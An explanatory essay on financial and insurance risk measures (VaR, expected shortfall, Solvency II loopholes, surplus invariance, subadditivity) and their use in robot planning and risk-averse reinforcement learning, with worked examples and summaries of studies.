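Goovaerts and colleagues use an example to show that VaR doesn't measure how large the losses beyond it are. One loss is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Another is equally likely to be anywhere in the two ranges 0 to 0.9 and 9.9 to 10. Both have a 90th percentile of 0.9, so a 90% VaR rule requires capital of 0.9 for each. But the average loss in the worst tenth of cases is 0.95 for the first and 9.95 for the second.

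An insurer with capital of 0.9 fails one year in ten in both cases. When it fails, it leaves an average of 0.05 unpaid in the first case and 9.05 in the second. Goovaerts and colleagues point out that anyone who compares risks by VaR implicitly assumes that the risks have similarly shaped distributions. That assumption may be reasonable for two car insurers but not for a car insurer and an earthquake insurer.

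The same problem can arise within one company as its business changes. *A Note on the Appropriate Choice of Risk Measures* models an insurer using the mean, variance and skewness of its results, then varies its investments and liabilities. The insurer can keep meeting a VaR requirement while its expected policyholder deficit, the average amount of claims it leaves unpaid, rises too high. In the cases examined, the insurer would need substantial extra capital to prevent this. The paper recommends that regulators monitor both the probability of failure and the expected policyholder deficit.

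ES is never lower than VaR at the same level, so an insurer that holds its 99% ES fails in at most 1% of years. The exact frequency depends on the distribution, and is about once in 260 years for the normal loss in the table and once in 400 years for the loss with the heaviest tail. Setting capital by ES therefore takes some account of the size of failures, because they must be rarer when they would be larger, whereas under VaR they can be equally frequent whatever their size.

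### What a VaR rule encourages

Capital is expensive, so a firm choosing between two risks has a reason to take the one that requires less capital. Mao and Wang (2019), in *Risk Aversion in Regulatory Capital Principles*, argue that a regulator should therefore judge a capital rule by the choices it encourages as well as by the amount of capital it requires.

The harm to society from a firm's loss can be measured as the part that exceeds the firm's capital and so goes unpaid. If one risk has a larger expected unpaid loss than another at every level of capital, it seems fair to require at least as much capital for it. Mao and Wang prove that the usual measures of required capital meet this condition only if they agree with second-order stochastic dominance, so expected shortfall (ES) meets it and value at risk (VaR) does not.

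Suleyman Basak and Alexander Shapiro showed in 2001 how a VaR limit can make large losses worse. They studied investors who maximise expected utility but must keep the probability of a loss beyond a given size below a limit. The limit lets the investors choose which bad outcomes to leave unprotected, and they choose the worst market crashes because protection against those is the most expensive.

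For example, an investor's wealth would be 60 in a crash and 80 in a mild fall, each with probability 1%, and a VaR limit requires wealth of at least 90 in 99% of cases. Protection costs 0.03 per unit paid in a crash and 0.015 per unit paid in a mild fall. Raising wealth to 90 would cost 0.90 for the crash but 0.15 for the mild fall, so the investor protects against the mild fall. The investor can fund this by giving up 5 units of wealth in the crash, which satisfies the limit but leaves 55 in a crash instead of 60.

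Basak and Shapiro found that investors with a VaR limit often hold more risky assets than investors with no limit, and lose more when large losses occur. They also found that investors with a limit on the expected size of losses, valued at market prices, lose less than investors with no limit when large losses occur.

An insurer can also sell protection against events that are too rare to affect its VaR. Suppose it charges 5 for a contract that pays 1,000 if a disaster with a probability of 0.4% happens. If this is its only business, its 99.5% VaR is −5, a gain. Its 99% ES is 0.4 × 1,000 − 5 = 395.

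Adding a second contract on an independent disaster raises the chance of at least one payment to about 0.8%, so the 99.5% VaR of the pair jumps to 990. The insurer could avoid that jump by putting each contract in a separate company.

### Two hundred companies

*Solvency II, or How to Sweep the Downside Risk Under the Carpet* (Weber, 2017) shows how far an insurer could take this idea. Suppose a group faces a loss that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, so its 99.5% VaR is 99.5. The group sets up 200 companies and has them sign contracts under which the first company bears the whole loss if it is between 99.5 and 100, the second if it is between 99 and 99.5, and so on down to zero.

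Each company now has only a 0.5% chance of losing anything, so its VaR is 0. If the regulator adds up the separate requirements, the group needs no capital. The total loss has not changed, and almost every year one of the companies has a loss that it has no capital to cover.

The group needs far fewer than 200 companies to reduce its capital requirement. With n companies, the total requirement under this scheme is the whole group's VaR at a probability of n × 0.5%, which in the example is 90 with 20 companies and 50 with 100. For a heavy-tailed loss that exceeds x with probability 1/x², using two companies instead of one reduces the requirement from 14.1 to 10.

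Weber proves a more general result for any measure that does not depend on the worst outcomes up to some fixed probability. If these probabilities add up to at least 1 across the group's companies, the group can reduce its total capital requirement to what it would be if the best possible outcome were certain. The result applies to range value at risk, an alternative to ES that averages VaR over a band of probabilities excluding the most extreme ones.

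Under range value at risk, payments between companies in a group can even make the group's total capital requirement negative. Suppose a regulator discards the worst quarter of outcomes and averages the rest. Two companies in a group agree that, if an event with probability 1/8 happens, the first will pay the second 600. The first company's loss falls within the discarded quarter, so its requirement stays at zero. The second company's gain counts, so its requirement falls by 600 × (1/8) / (3/4) = 100. The group needs 100 less capital, although it has gained nothing overall. Larger payments produce larger reductions, but Weber notes that limits on companies' debts would make the most extreme cases unrealistic.

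A coherent measure such as ES prevents all of this, because splitting a loss can never reduce the total requirement. A VaR rule needs separate provisions to stop it. Solvency II requires insurance groups to calculate a requirement from consolidated accounts, which treat the group as one firm, so contracts between its companies cancel out. Weber doubts that this is enough, because a group might place some companies outside Europe or avoid being classed as a group. Work by Embrechts, Liu and Wang on a related class of measures suggests that independent firms could reach similar arrangements by trading with each other.

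The practical danger is hard to judge. The contracts would have to depend on the group's exact result, and Weber leaves open how a firm could build them from traded assets. He proves what the formula permits but gives no example of an insurer that has used such contracts.

### Profits that count against a loss

ES is better than VaR at taking account of large losses, but it isn't fully one-sided. Suppose a firm loses 1,000 with probability 0.5% and otherwise gains G. The worst 1% of cases consists half of the loss and half of the gain, so:

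99% ES = (1,000 − G)/2

If the firm holds exactly this much capital, a larger gain in good years leaves creditors worse off in bad ones:

| Gain G | Required capital | Expected unpaid claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 495 | 2.53 |
| 500 | 250 | 3.75 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 5.00 |

When G is 1,000, the firm needs no capital, although it still has the same chance of losing 1,000. When G is higher, ES is negative, so the owners could withdraw money in advance. If G is 3,000, they could take out 1,000, and a loss would then leave creditors 2,000 short.

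A milder version of the same effect occurs with ordinary losses. If a loss is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, its 90% ES is 0.95. An insurer that holds this much capital cannot pay in full in the worst 5% of cases and has money left over in the next worst 5%. The ES calculation offsets the unpaid claims exactly with this surplus, but policyholders in the worst cases cannot collect money left over in the others.

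The distortion is small for a firm with thin profit margins, as the row for a gain of 10 shows. A typical insurance contract that could lose 1,000 earns only a few units in a good year. Large gains matter more if a very profitable firm takes on a rare but enormous risk, because its ordinary profits reduce the capital it needs for that risk.

Profits already earned protect policyholders if the firm keeps them, because they add to its capital for the next year, but shareholders may take them out as dividends. When a disaster happens, policyholders get no such protection from the profits the firm would have earned without it.

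### Leaving the surplus out

Several researchers have proposed risk measures that ignore the size of gains, and *The limitations of comonotonic additive risk measures* (Santos, Righi and Horta, 2024) reviews their work. In the strictest version, which Cont, Deguest and He (2013) and Staum (2013) studied, a regulator replaces every gain with zero before measuring the risk. Such measures are called loss-based, and the property is called excess invariance. The reasoning is that owners have limited liability, so they keep the surplus in good years while creditors bear losses beyond the firm's capital in bad ones. Santos and colleagues add that the property also suits clearing houses, which collect deposits from traders to ensure that the traders can pay their losses.

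If the regulator replaces gains with zero in the last example, the 99% ES is 500 for every value of G. This number is no longer the capital that the firm needs, because after adding 500 in cash, the firm can still lose 500 with probability 0.5%, so the measure falls only to 250. The measure reaches zero when the firm adds 1,000.

With an ordinary measure of required capital, adding 1 in cash always reduces the requirement by 1. Excess invariance rules this out for loss-based measures, because a guaranteed gain of 100 and a guaranteed gain of 200 both contain no loss and so have the same risk. The regulator therefore has to choose a tolerated level of risk and then work out how much capital brings the firm down to it. With a tolerance of 100, the firm in the example needs 800. A tolerance of zero would require it to cover its largest possible loss, however unlikely.

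Koch-Medina and Munari, with various co-authors, studied a weaker condition called surplus invariance. Under this condition, a regulator that accepts one firm as adequately capitalised must also accept any other firm whose shortfall is at most as large in every scenario, whatever the two firms' gains. Measures that satisfy this condition can still treat cash in the ordinary way.

VaR passes this test because the probability of being unable to pay does not depend on the size of any gain. ES fails it because, in the example with G at 1,000, it accepts the firm with no capital but rejects a firm that loses 1,000 in the same cases and breaks even in the others.

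Shortfall risk measures, which Föllmer and Schied introduced in 2002, also pass. The simplest one requires the smallest amount of capital that keeps expected unpaid claims at or below a fixed allowance:

Required capital = the smallest m for which E[max(loss − m, 0)] ≤ allowance

With an allowance of 1, the firm that loses 1,000 with probability 0.5% needs capital of 800, which leaves an expected uncovered loss of 0.005 × 200 = 1. The gain G does not affect this amount. This measure controls the same quantity as the expected policyholder deficit and accounts for both the size and frequency of losses.

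However, a fixed allowance does not grow with the firm. If the firm doubles in size and can lose 2,000, it needs 1,800 in capital rather than 1,600. The allowance is therefore stricter for large firms than for small ones.

Something like this is unavoidable for a measure that depends only on the sizes and probabilities of gains and losses. Suppose such a measure is surplus invariant, scales with the position and never charges more for a combination than for its parts. Now suppose it accepts a firm that has no capital and a 0.5% chance of a loss. Then:

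1. It also accepts the loss without any of the firm's gains, because the surplus does not matter.
2. It accepts a loss a thousand times as large, because a thousand times a requirement of zero is still zero.
3. It accepts that loss whichever event triggers it, provided that the event has a probability of 0.5%.
4. It accepts 200 such losses together, each with a different trigger, even if one of the triggers is certain to occur.

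A firm certain to make a huge loss would then need no capital. To avoid this, the measure has to require enough capital to rule out any possibility that a firm can't pay, which means capital equal to the firm's largest possible loss. Santos and colleagues prove that, among the usual measures that add up exactly for risks that always move together, only VaR and its extreme cases are surplus invariant, and only the maximum loss also rewards diversification.

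Regulators who want to ignore surpluses must therefore give something up. Using VaR means losing the reward for diversification, using the maximum loss makes most insurance unaffordable, and using a shortfall risk measure means losing proportional scaling. The loss of scaling is the easiest to accept, and a regulator can avoid it by setting the allowance as a fixed share of each insurer's liabilities, so that capital doubles when the business doubles. The requirement then depends on the size of the liabilities as well as on the distribution of gains and losses.

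### Whether merging should reduce capital

Subadditivity, the rule that combining risks never raises the total capital requirement, has been the most disputed of the coherence properties. The best argument for it is based on how creditors fare when two firms merge and pool their capital.

Suppose two insurers each have capital of 60. One loses 150 and the other loses nothing. If they are separate, the first leaves 90 unpaid while the second has 60 to spare. If they have merged, the spare 60 helps to pay the claims and only 30 goes unpaid. With the same total capital, merging can never increase the total amount unpaid, so a regulator who cares only about that total has no reason to demand more capital after a merger. The regulator can also add up the requirements of separate firms and know that the sum is enough for the firms combined. Weber mentions a similar advantage inside a firm, which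 can give each department its own risk limit without exceeding the limit for the whole firm.

It is harder to determine how much less capital the merged firm should hold. Suppose two independent insurers each have a 1% chance of losing 100. The 99% ES is 100 for each, so if each holds that much capital, both can always pay. After a merger, the ES is only 101. If the merged firm holds 101 and both losses happen in the same year, a 1 in 10,000 chance, it leaves 99 unpaid.

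The merger has therefore raised policyholders' expected losses slightly, by 0.01 a year, and freed 99 of capital. This saves about 4.7 a year at 4.75%, the rate that the revised Solvency II will use to value the cost of insurers' capital. The reduction in capital looks worthwhile here, but policyholders bear the extra risk and may receive little of the saving.

Goovaerts and colleagues object to imposing subadditivity on every combination of risks. Insuring two buildings in the same earthquake zone is more dangerous than insuring two that are far apart, and they argue that the premium for both should be more than twice the premium for one. The exponential measure from the section on the costs of decisions has this property. With a risk aversion of 0.01, it gives these figures for buildings that each have a 1% chance of a loss of 100:

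| Buildings | Exponential measure | 99% ES |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1.70 | 100 |
| Two, independent | 3.41 | 101 |
| Two, destroyed together | 6.19 | 200 |

ES is also higher for the nearby buildings than for the other pair, so both measures rank the pairs the same way. They differ in how the capital requirement changes when a risk doubles. The requirement doubles under ES and more than doubles under the other measure.

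Goovaerts and colleagues also show that adding dependent risks can ruin a previously safe insurer. Suppose an insurer has 50 in capital, charges 1 to insure each building, and pays 10 for each one an earthquake destroys. After an earthquake that destroys every insured building, the insurer has 5 left if it covered five buildings, but is 4 short if it covered six. This example is a good argument against assuming that more business always makes an insurer safer. It does not rule out a subadditive capital rule, because requiring 9 in capital for each building would be subadditive and would limit the insurer to five buildings.

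Their argument about reinsurance is weaker because it leaves out the other risks a reinsurer holds. They say that if dividing a risk never reduces the total requirement, an insurer and a reinsurer together need at least as much capital as the insurer alone. They conclude that nobody would buy reinsurance, since reinsurers also charge extra for large risks. However, adding a risk to others can require much less capital than holding it alone. In the table, a company that already insures one building needs only 1 more in capital to take on an independent second one, while a company that insures only the second building needs 100.

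The most serious objection concerns firms that are deliberately kept separate. Goovaerts and colleagues note that when a subsidiary goes bankrupt, the rest of the group does not have to pay its remaining losses. In the example of the two insurers with capital of 60, separation leaves the group with 60 and a merger leaves it with nothing. The owners therefore prefer separation, and so do the second insurer's policyholders, whose claims were safe before the merger but who now have to share a shortfall of 30. Merging reduces the total unpaid by making some people's claims less safe.

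Solvency II has its own way of rewarding diversification. Its standard formula calculates a 99.5% VaR for each type of risk and combines the results with correlation coefficients, as Article 104 provides in the copy at Lawplayer. For two types of risk with requirements a and b and a correlation r, the formula is:

Combined requirement = √(a² + b² + 2rab)

If each requirement is 100 and the correlation is 0.25, the combined requirement is 158. The result can never exceed 200, so the formula is subadditive even though VaR is not. It is exact when losses are jointly elliptical and measured from their means, but it can badly understate the risk of rare disasters. The two disaster contracts described earlier each have a VaR close to zero, so the formula would give a total close to zero, while the true VaR of the pair is 990.

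Whether a group deserves any reduction also depends on whether its companies can help each other. *Intragroup transfers, intragroup diversification and their risk assessment* (2015) models groups ranging from those that can move capital freely to those that cannot move it at all. If the second insurer's 60 cannot reach the first insurer's policyholders, those policyholders lose 90, even though the group's consolidated accounts show a shortfall of only 30. Consolidated accounts are also misleading if a group can move the money but chooses to let a subsidiary fail. Weber therefore proposes that a group whose capital is calculated as if it were one firm should be jointly liable for all its companies' debts.

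## Risk measures for robots and learned policies

A robot can't be sure how a plan will turn out, because its wheels may slip, a pedestrian may step out, or its map may be wrong. Planning software therefore predicts many possible futures for each plan and adds up the costs in each one, such as time, energy and damage. This gives a distribution of total costs, and the planner needs a rule for turning it into a score. This is harder than choosing an investment because a robot makes many decisions in a row and often has to learn the distribution by trial and error.

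### Scoring a plan

Suppose a delivery robot can drive down a busy corridor quickly, drive down it slowly, or take a detour. On either corridor run it hits something with probability 2%. A fast run costs 4, or 204 with a collision. A slow run costs 8, or 28 with a collision. The detour always costs 10. The table scores the plans in four ways, using CVaR, the usual name in robotics for expected shortfall:

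| Score | Fast | Slow | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 8.0 | 8.4 | 10 |
| Mean plus 0.01 × variance | 15.8 | 8.5 | 10 |
| Probability of collision | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 84 | 16 | 10 |

A planner chooses the fast run if it minimises expected cost, the slow run if it minimises mean plus variance, and the detour if it minimises CVaR. Roboticists call a cap on the probability of collision a chance constraint. A 1% cap rules out both corridor runs, while a 2% cap allows both, and a planner that then minimises expected cost chooses the fast one.

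Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, consider chance constraints suitable for events that either happen or don't, but not for costs that vary in size. CVaR adds little for a yes-or-no event. If a collision costs 1 and has probability q, the CVaR over the worst fraction p is q/p as long as q is below p, so it ranks plans by the probability of collision. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) trains a small wheeled robot under a CVaR limit and assigns a cost of 1 to every time step the robot spends in collision or too close to an obstacle, so the total cost also depends on how long the danger lasts.

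Expected cost and worst-case cost are the two extremes. Majumdar and Pavone doubt that passengers would be satisfied with a car that does not crash on average, and note that a car which must never crash would never drive. *RCSP* (2026), a method for navigating among moving obstacles, gives a more practical objection to worst-case scoring. A single extreme or noisy sampled future can determine a command's score, so the robot may brake, hesitate or take a long detour even though most futures are safe. The score also depends on how many futures the planner samples. A one-in-a-thousand accident has a 10% chance of appearing among 100 samples and a 63% chance among 1,000. CVaR averages over a fixed share of the samples, those with the highest costs, so extra samples make it more accurate without making it steadily more cautious.

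### Six axioms for a robot's deposit

Majumdar and Pavone imagine a government agency that certifies robots. Before an owner can use a robot, the agency demands a deposit large enough, in its judgement, to cover the costs the robot may cause. The deposit is the robot's measured risk. All costs must be in money, and the deposit should then satisfy six axioms, the first four of which are the coherence properties from earlier, restated for costs:

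1. Monotonicity: if one robot car costs no more than another in sunshine and no more in rain, its deposit is no larger.
2. Translation invariance: a fixed charge of 50 per trip raises the deposit by exactly 50.
3. Positive homogeneity: if every possible cost doubles, the deposit doubles.
4. Subadditivity: the deposit for two robots together is at most the sum of their separate deposits, because one may do well when the other fails.
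5. Comonotone additivity: if the costs of two robots always rise and fall together, perhaps because the same ice stops both, the joint deposit is exactly the sum.
6. Law invariance: two tasks with the same costs at the same probabilities need the same deposit, whichever events cause the costs.

Expected cost, worst-case cost and CVaR satisfy all six. So does any weighted average of CVaRs at different levels, and a theorem from finance shows that no other measure does.

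Mean plus variance fails the first axiom. Majumdar and Pavone compare two controllers under four equally likely disturbances. The first has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first costs less under one disturbance and the same under the others, but its mean plus variance is 3.75, against 3.44 for the second, so a robot minimizing this score would choose the second.

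Value at risk (VaR) fails only subadditivity, but their example for it is more alarming:

| Probability | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of first option | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Cost of second option | 1 | 1.99 | 10 billion |

At the 30% level, VaR is 2 for the first option and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimizes VaR picks the second. CVaR is 2.7 for the first and about 6.7 billion for the second.

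Their list of the axioms each measure satisfies contains an error. It lists mean plus variance as satisfying only law invariance, but this measure also satisfies translation invariance, because adding a constant to the cost raises the mean by that constant and leaves the variance unchanged. The mean plus the semideviation satisfies every axiom except comonotone additivity. The exponential measure, which control engineers have long used, satisfies only monotonicity, translation invariance and law invariance.

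Some of the axioms are harder to justify than monotonicity. Positive homogeneity, for example, excludes the view that a crash ten times as expensive can be more than ten times as risky. An owner whom the larger crash would bankrupt may reasonably hold that view. Majumdar and Pavone defend the axiom on the ground that doubling every cost is like changing the unit of money. But the exponential measure, which doesn't satisfy the axiom, also gives consistent results after a change of unit, provided that the user converts its risk-aversion parameter too.

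They have their own doubts about subadditivity and comonotone additivity in low-level control. A humanoid robot may incur one penalty for leaning and another for looking away from its target. It can't do one task without the other, so it is unclear what it would mean to add separate deposits for the two penalties.

Coherent measures also give robots some protection when their models of the world are wrong, as they often are. Every such measure equals the highest expected cost over some set of probability distributions. For CVaR over the worst 5%, the set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than 20 times as likely as the robot's model does. In the fast corridor run, the worst of these distributions raises the probability of collision from 2% to 40%. The expected cost is then 0.4 × 204 + 0.6 × 4 = 84, which is the CVaR in the table. A planner that minimises CVaR therefore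 also guards against a model that greatly underestimates the danger. *Learning Smooth State-Dependent Traversability from Dense Point Clouds* (2025), which presents a method for driving over rough ground, uses CVaR because it is coherent.

### Plans that a robot abandons

The axioms concern a single decision. In a sequence of decisions, a robot can make a plan and later abandon it, even though it has learned nothing surprising. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example. It uses rewards, so CVaR is the average reward in the worst 10% of cases, and higher is better.

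At the start, the agent can stop with a loss of 4 or go on. If it goes on, it receives 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise reaches a second choice. There it can take 0 for certain, or gamble on a 90% chance of gaining 1 and a 10% chance of losing 2. The figures look different from the two points:

| Second choice | CVaR seen from the start | CVaR seen on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Take 0 | 0 | 0 |
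| Gamble | 0.7 | −2 |

From the start, the worst 10% of cases are exactly those in which the agent reaches the second choice, so CVaR averages over the whole gamble and equals 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7. Once the agent reaches that choice, the worst 10% of the remaining outcomes contains only the loss of 2, so CVaR is −2 and the agent declines the gamble it had planned to take.

One remedy is for the agent to commit to its original evaluation and carry out its plan, changing the fraction in the CVaR as events unfold, here from 10% at the start to 100% at the second choice. Another is to nest the measure. The agent works backwards from the end, replaces each later situation with its CVaR, and applies CVaR again to those values. Majumdar and Pavone recommend nesting for robots because later choices then never contradict earlier ones, although they admit the resulting number is hard to interpret.

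Nesting can also make an agent extremely cautious. Gagne and Dayan extend the example so that after the second choice, a chain of further unlucky steps, each with probability 0.1, can end in a loss of 5. At the start, the probability of that loss is only one in 10,000. But at each stage the bad branch makes up the entire worst 10% of outcomes, so the agent values continuing at −5 from the start. It therefore prefers to stop at once with a certain loss of 4.

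Another simulation placed an agent on a grid above a lava pit. Leaving on the right earned 3, leaving on the left lost 2, and falling into the pit lost 15. Moves to the right were twice as likely to slip downwards. With CVaR over the worst 18% of outcomes, the agent that committed in advance headed right from every square. The agent that reapplied the same CVaR at every square set out to the right but turned back once it slipped. The nested agent went left from the start. At much higher or lower levels of caution, the differences mostly disappeared.

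None of these approaches is right for every robot. Committing in advance gives the best result for someone who cares only about the mission as a whole. But it makes a robot that has had bad luck take risks it would have avoided if it had started from the same place, and people nearby have reason to object. Nesting avoids this problem but makes the robot abandon some worthwhile missions.

*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) instead applies CVaR to the cost of each step. In one of its four simulated tasks, a pursuit game, entering a danger zone yields +10 with probability 0.9 and −90 with probability 0.1, which is gamble B from the first section. The expected value is zero, so a planner that uses expected cost has no reason to stay out, while one that uses CVaR over the worst 10% does. Over 500 runs, one of the new planners reduced the measured tail cost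 there by 97% compared with its expected-cost counterpart. Across the four tasks, the new planners also had fewer dangerous encounters than the expected-cost planners, which is stronger evidence than the lower tail cost because they are designed to minimise tail cost. They usually beat nested planners as well, with exceptions in two tasks, including the pursuit game.

### A bandit with a lucky arm

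In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, observes the rewards and shifts towards actions that have paid well. The rule it arrives at, which gives the probability of each action in each situation, is its policy. The simplest test is a bandit, a set of slot-machine arms with unknown rewards. Spooner and Savani used one with three arms, taken from a 2015 paper by Tamar and colleagues. The table takes the paper's 6 for arm B as a variance, which is the usual notation:

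| Arm | Reward | Mean | Variance | Semivariance | Average shortfall below 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | normal | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| B | normal | 4 | 6 | 3 | 0.05 |
| C | Pareto, never below 1 | 3 | infinite | 1.9 | 0 |

A Pareto distribution has many small values and a few very large ones. For arm C, the probability of a reward above x is 1/x^1.5. This probability falls quickly enough for the mean to be finite but too slowly for the variance to be finite.

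Arm B is best for a learner that cares only about the mean. Arm C suits a learner that wants to avoid losses, because its reward is never below 1 and averages 3. However, C's large gains alone make its variance infinite, so any penalty on variance, however small, rules it out. Its semivariance is finite, because no reward can fall more than 2 below the mean. A penalty on the average shortfall below 0 favours C over B once the penalty's weight exceeds about 19.

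A learner that estimates variance from samples always gets a finite estimate, but for arm C that estimate keeps jumping as larger rewards arrive. Among 5,000 draws from the arm, the largest is typically around 300, and that one draw adds about 17 to the estimated variance. The arm therefore looks more dangerous the longer the learner samples it, even though the jumps come from unusually high rewards.

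Spooner and Savani trained one ordinary learner and two that penalised lower partial moments, one using the average shortfall and the other the average squared shortfall. Both risk-averse learners had settled on arm C after about 5,000 samples, while the method of Tamar and colleagues had needed about 100,000. The new method learned quickly in this test, but Spooner and Savani chose an arm on which variance was bound to fail because the rewards had infinite variance, and few robots face such rewards.

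### Learning a shortfall one step at a time

Each pull in a bandit problem is a complete trial, so the learner sees every shortfall directly. A robot may have to take hundreds of steps before it knows its total reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids this wait by using the fact that the expected total reward from now on equals the expected reward of the next step plus the expected total after it. The learner can therefore correct its estimate after every step, a method called temporal-difference learning.

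Shortfalls don't add up in this way. If a robot loses 10 and then gains 10, the first step falls short of 0 but the total does not. Spooner and Savani therefore learn an upper bound. If a target t for the sum of two rewards X and Y is split into t₁ + t₂, then:

max(t − X − Y, 0) ≤ max(t₁ − X, 0) + max(t₂ − Y, 0)

A surplus on one reward can offset a shortfall on the other on the left-hand side but not on the right. Applying the inequality again and again gives a bound for any number of steps:

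Bound from now = expected shortfall of the next reward + γ × bound from the next step

Here γ is a discount factor, a number of at most 1 that makes later rewards count less. The equation has the same form as the one for expected totals, with each reward replaced by its shortfall, so standard algorithms can learn its solution. The learner maximises the expected total minus a weight times the bound. An automatic rule raises the weight whenever the bound exceeds a chosen tolerance.

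However, the learner treats every temporary setback as a loss. For the robot that loses 10 and then gains 10, the true shortfall is 0, but the bound is 10 with a target of 0 at each step and no discounting. A designer can tighten the bound by choosing lower targets for steps expected to go badly, but this requires knowing the task well. The inequality holds only for the average shortfall, not for its square.

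The bandit could not test the bound because it has only one step, so there is nothing to add up. Spooner and Savani tested the bound in two financial simulations. In the first, the learner divided money between cash and an asset that was hard to sell and might default. Loosening the tolerance produced policies that earned more on average but had larger true shortfalls and worse extreme results, so tightening the bound did reduce the shortfall it stands in for. In the second, the learner decided how much to invest and how much to spend over up to 200 periods, with a penalty for spending less in total than it began with. A tighter tolerance again lowered both the mean and the shortfall.

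### Nine measures in four tasks

Variance has been the usual measure of variability in risk-averse reinforcement learning, and researchers are still developing alternatives. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared nine measures. In this comparison, a policy's score was its mean total reward minus a weight times the measure. The learner uses sampled attempts to estimate the policy gradient, which is how a small change in the policy would change its score, and then moves the policy in the direction that raises the score.

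The first task was a maze with two routes. The shorter one passed through a square with a random reward that averaged −1, the same as every other step. A risk-averse learner should take the longer route. The researchers tried normal, Pareto and uniform noise, and a distribution with outliers. In LunarLander, a simulated landing craft received an extra random reward, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100, if it landed on the right-hand side. The last two tasks, balancing a pole and making a robot run, added noise to the rewards in certain positions.

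Variance and semivariance did badly throughout. Both square the total reward's deviations, so a few unusual attempts dominate the estimated gradient and the policy changes erratically. Scaling the rewards down to prevent this also changes the problem the learner is solving, because dividing them by 10 divides the mean by 10 but the variance by 100.

Four measures were reliable in most of the tests:

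- CVaR deviation, the mean minus the average of the worst cases;
- Gini deviation, half the average distance between the results of two independent attempts;
- mean absolute deviation;
- semideviation.

In LunarLander, policies trained with these four landed on the quiet side more than 80% of the time. Policies trained with the standard deviation or the average distance from the median did so less than 60% of the time. For the running robot, the seven measures other than variance and semivariance all led to higher rewards than ordinary training. Policies trained with the interquartile range avoided the noisy area best, followed by those trained with Gini deviation and CVaR deviation. In the maze, however, the interquartile range had been very sensitive to its settings.

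Whether a measure counts gains made little difference to these results. Two general measures (Gini deviation and mean absolute deviation) and two downside measures (CVaR deviation and semideviation) all worked, and the two that failed worst included one of each type. Squaring mattered more, although the squared shortfall had caused no trouble in Spooner and Savani's bandit, where each trial had only one reward.

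The tasks were also poorly suited to distinguishing downside measures from general ones. Most of the added noise was symmetric, so a policy that avoided it reduced good and bad surprises equally. The comparison is good evidence about which measures software can learn with, but it provides little evidence about which ones a designer should want.

Variance remains in use. *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses mean minus variance for a spacecraft that inspects several targets. Its method learns the quantiles of the total reward and computes the variance from them, so it does not depend on the unstable gradient that Luo and colleagues describe. The paper notes that CVaR could also come from the same estimates.

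### Where deviations in both directions are costly

In much of what a robot must do well, deviations in either direction are bad. A legged robot told to walk at 1 metre per second is wrong at both 0.8 and 1.2, and a sudden jerk in any direction strains the motors. Robots' reward functions therefore include penalties for deviations in both directions, for the same reason that manufacturing counts both.

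Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, trained a four-legged robot with a reward that was highest at the commanded speed and decreased equally above and below it. Other reward terms penalised the squares of the robot's vertical speed, tilt and joint acceleration. Zeng and Dixit then applied CVaR, a one-sided measure, to the total reward.

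These choices don't conflict, because the reward function defines what counts as a good result and already penalises a robot for walking too fast. Once the totals include such penalties, a higher total is better, and penalising unusually high totals would bring back the problem of the wasteful controller. A two-sided penalty on the total makes sense only if someone needs the total itself to be predictable, such as an operator who must book a fixed time slot for each delivery.

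*ASTER* (2026) trains a drone to carry a load on a cable, using a reward that includes both a one-sided and a symmetric penalty. The one-sided penalty is a fixed amount that applies if the load swings above the rotors, where the cable could tangle in them, but not when it hangs below them, however far. The symmetric penalty is proportional to the size of the change between consecutive commands, whatever its direction.

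### Tests on legged and off-road machines

Zeng and Dixit provide the most direct recent comparison on a real machine. They trained policies in simulation on flat ground. Each maximised the mean reward while keeping the average of its worst attempts above a limit, and the policies differed in whether that average covered the worst 5% or the worst 25%. An ordinary policy had no such limit. A Unitree Go2, a robot about the size of a dog, then used the policies on flat ground, on a ramp, and on artificial grass with soft cones hidden underneath:

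| | Worst 5% | Worst 25% | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: success | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Flat: average time | 18 s | 15 s | 12 s |
| Ramp: success | 55% | 70% | 30% |
| Ramp: reward per second | 0.95 | 1.32 | 1.18 |
| Grass: success | 85% | 60% | 55% |
| Grass: reward per second | 1.01 | 1.14 | 1.09 |

On flat ground, caution only slowed the robot down. On the ramp, the ordinary policy often lost its balance, while the most cautious one took such short steps that it sometimes failed to climb. On the grass, the most cautious policy stayed upright most often. The paper reports only 15 trials for each combination, though several of its percentages are impossible with 15 trials and all of them are consistent with 20. With either number, a success rate of 55% has a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points, so only the largest differences are informative.

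The simulations were much larger and gave similar results. Zeng and Dixit tested six policies under eight disturbances that were absent from training. With delayed commands or drifting speed readings, the policy trained on the worst 5% earned nearly twice the ordinary policy's reward, both on average and in the tail. The policy trained on the worst 25% did best with altered friction and with out-of-date sensor readings. The ordinary policy did best on a slope and with altered motor settings, the two conditions closest to training. A downside measure can raise the average result when conditions differ from those in training, which fits the interpretation of CVaR as insurance against a wrong model.

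No level of caution was best everywhere, so Zeng and Dixit used a bandit algorithm to select among three policies while the robot ran, gradually favouring the one that received the most reward. Within about two minutes, it settled on the ordinary policy on flat ground and the 25% policy on the ramp. On grass, it ruled out the 5% policy, which led to the fewest falls but yielded less reward per second. Selecting by average reward alone undid the caution introduced in training, which Zeng and Dixit acknowledge as a limitation.

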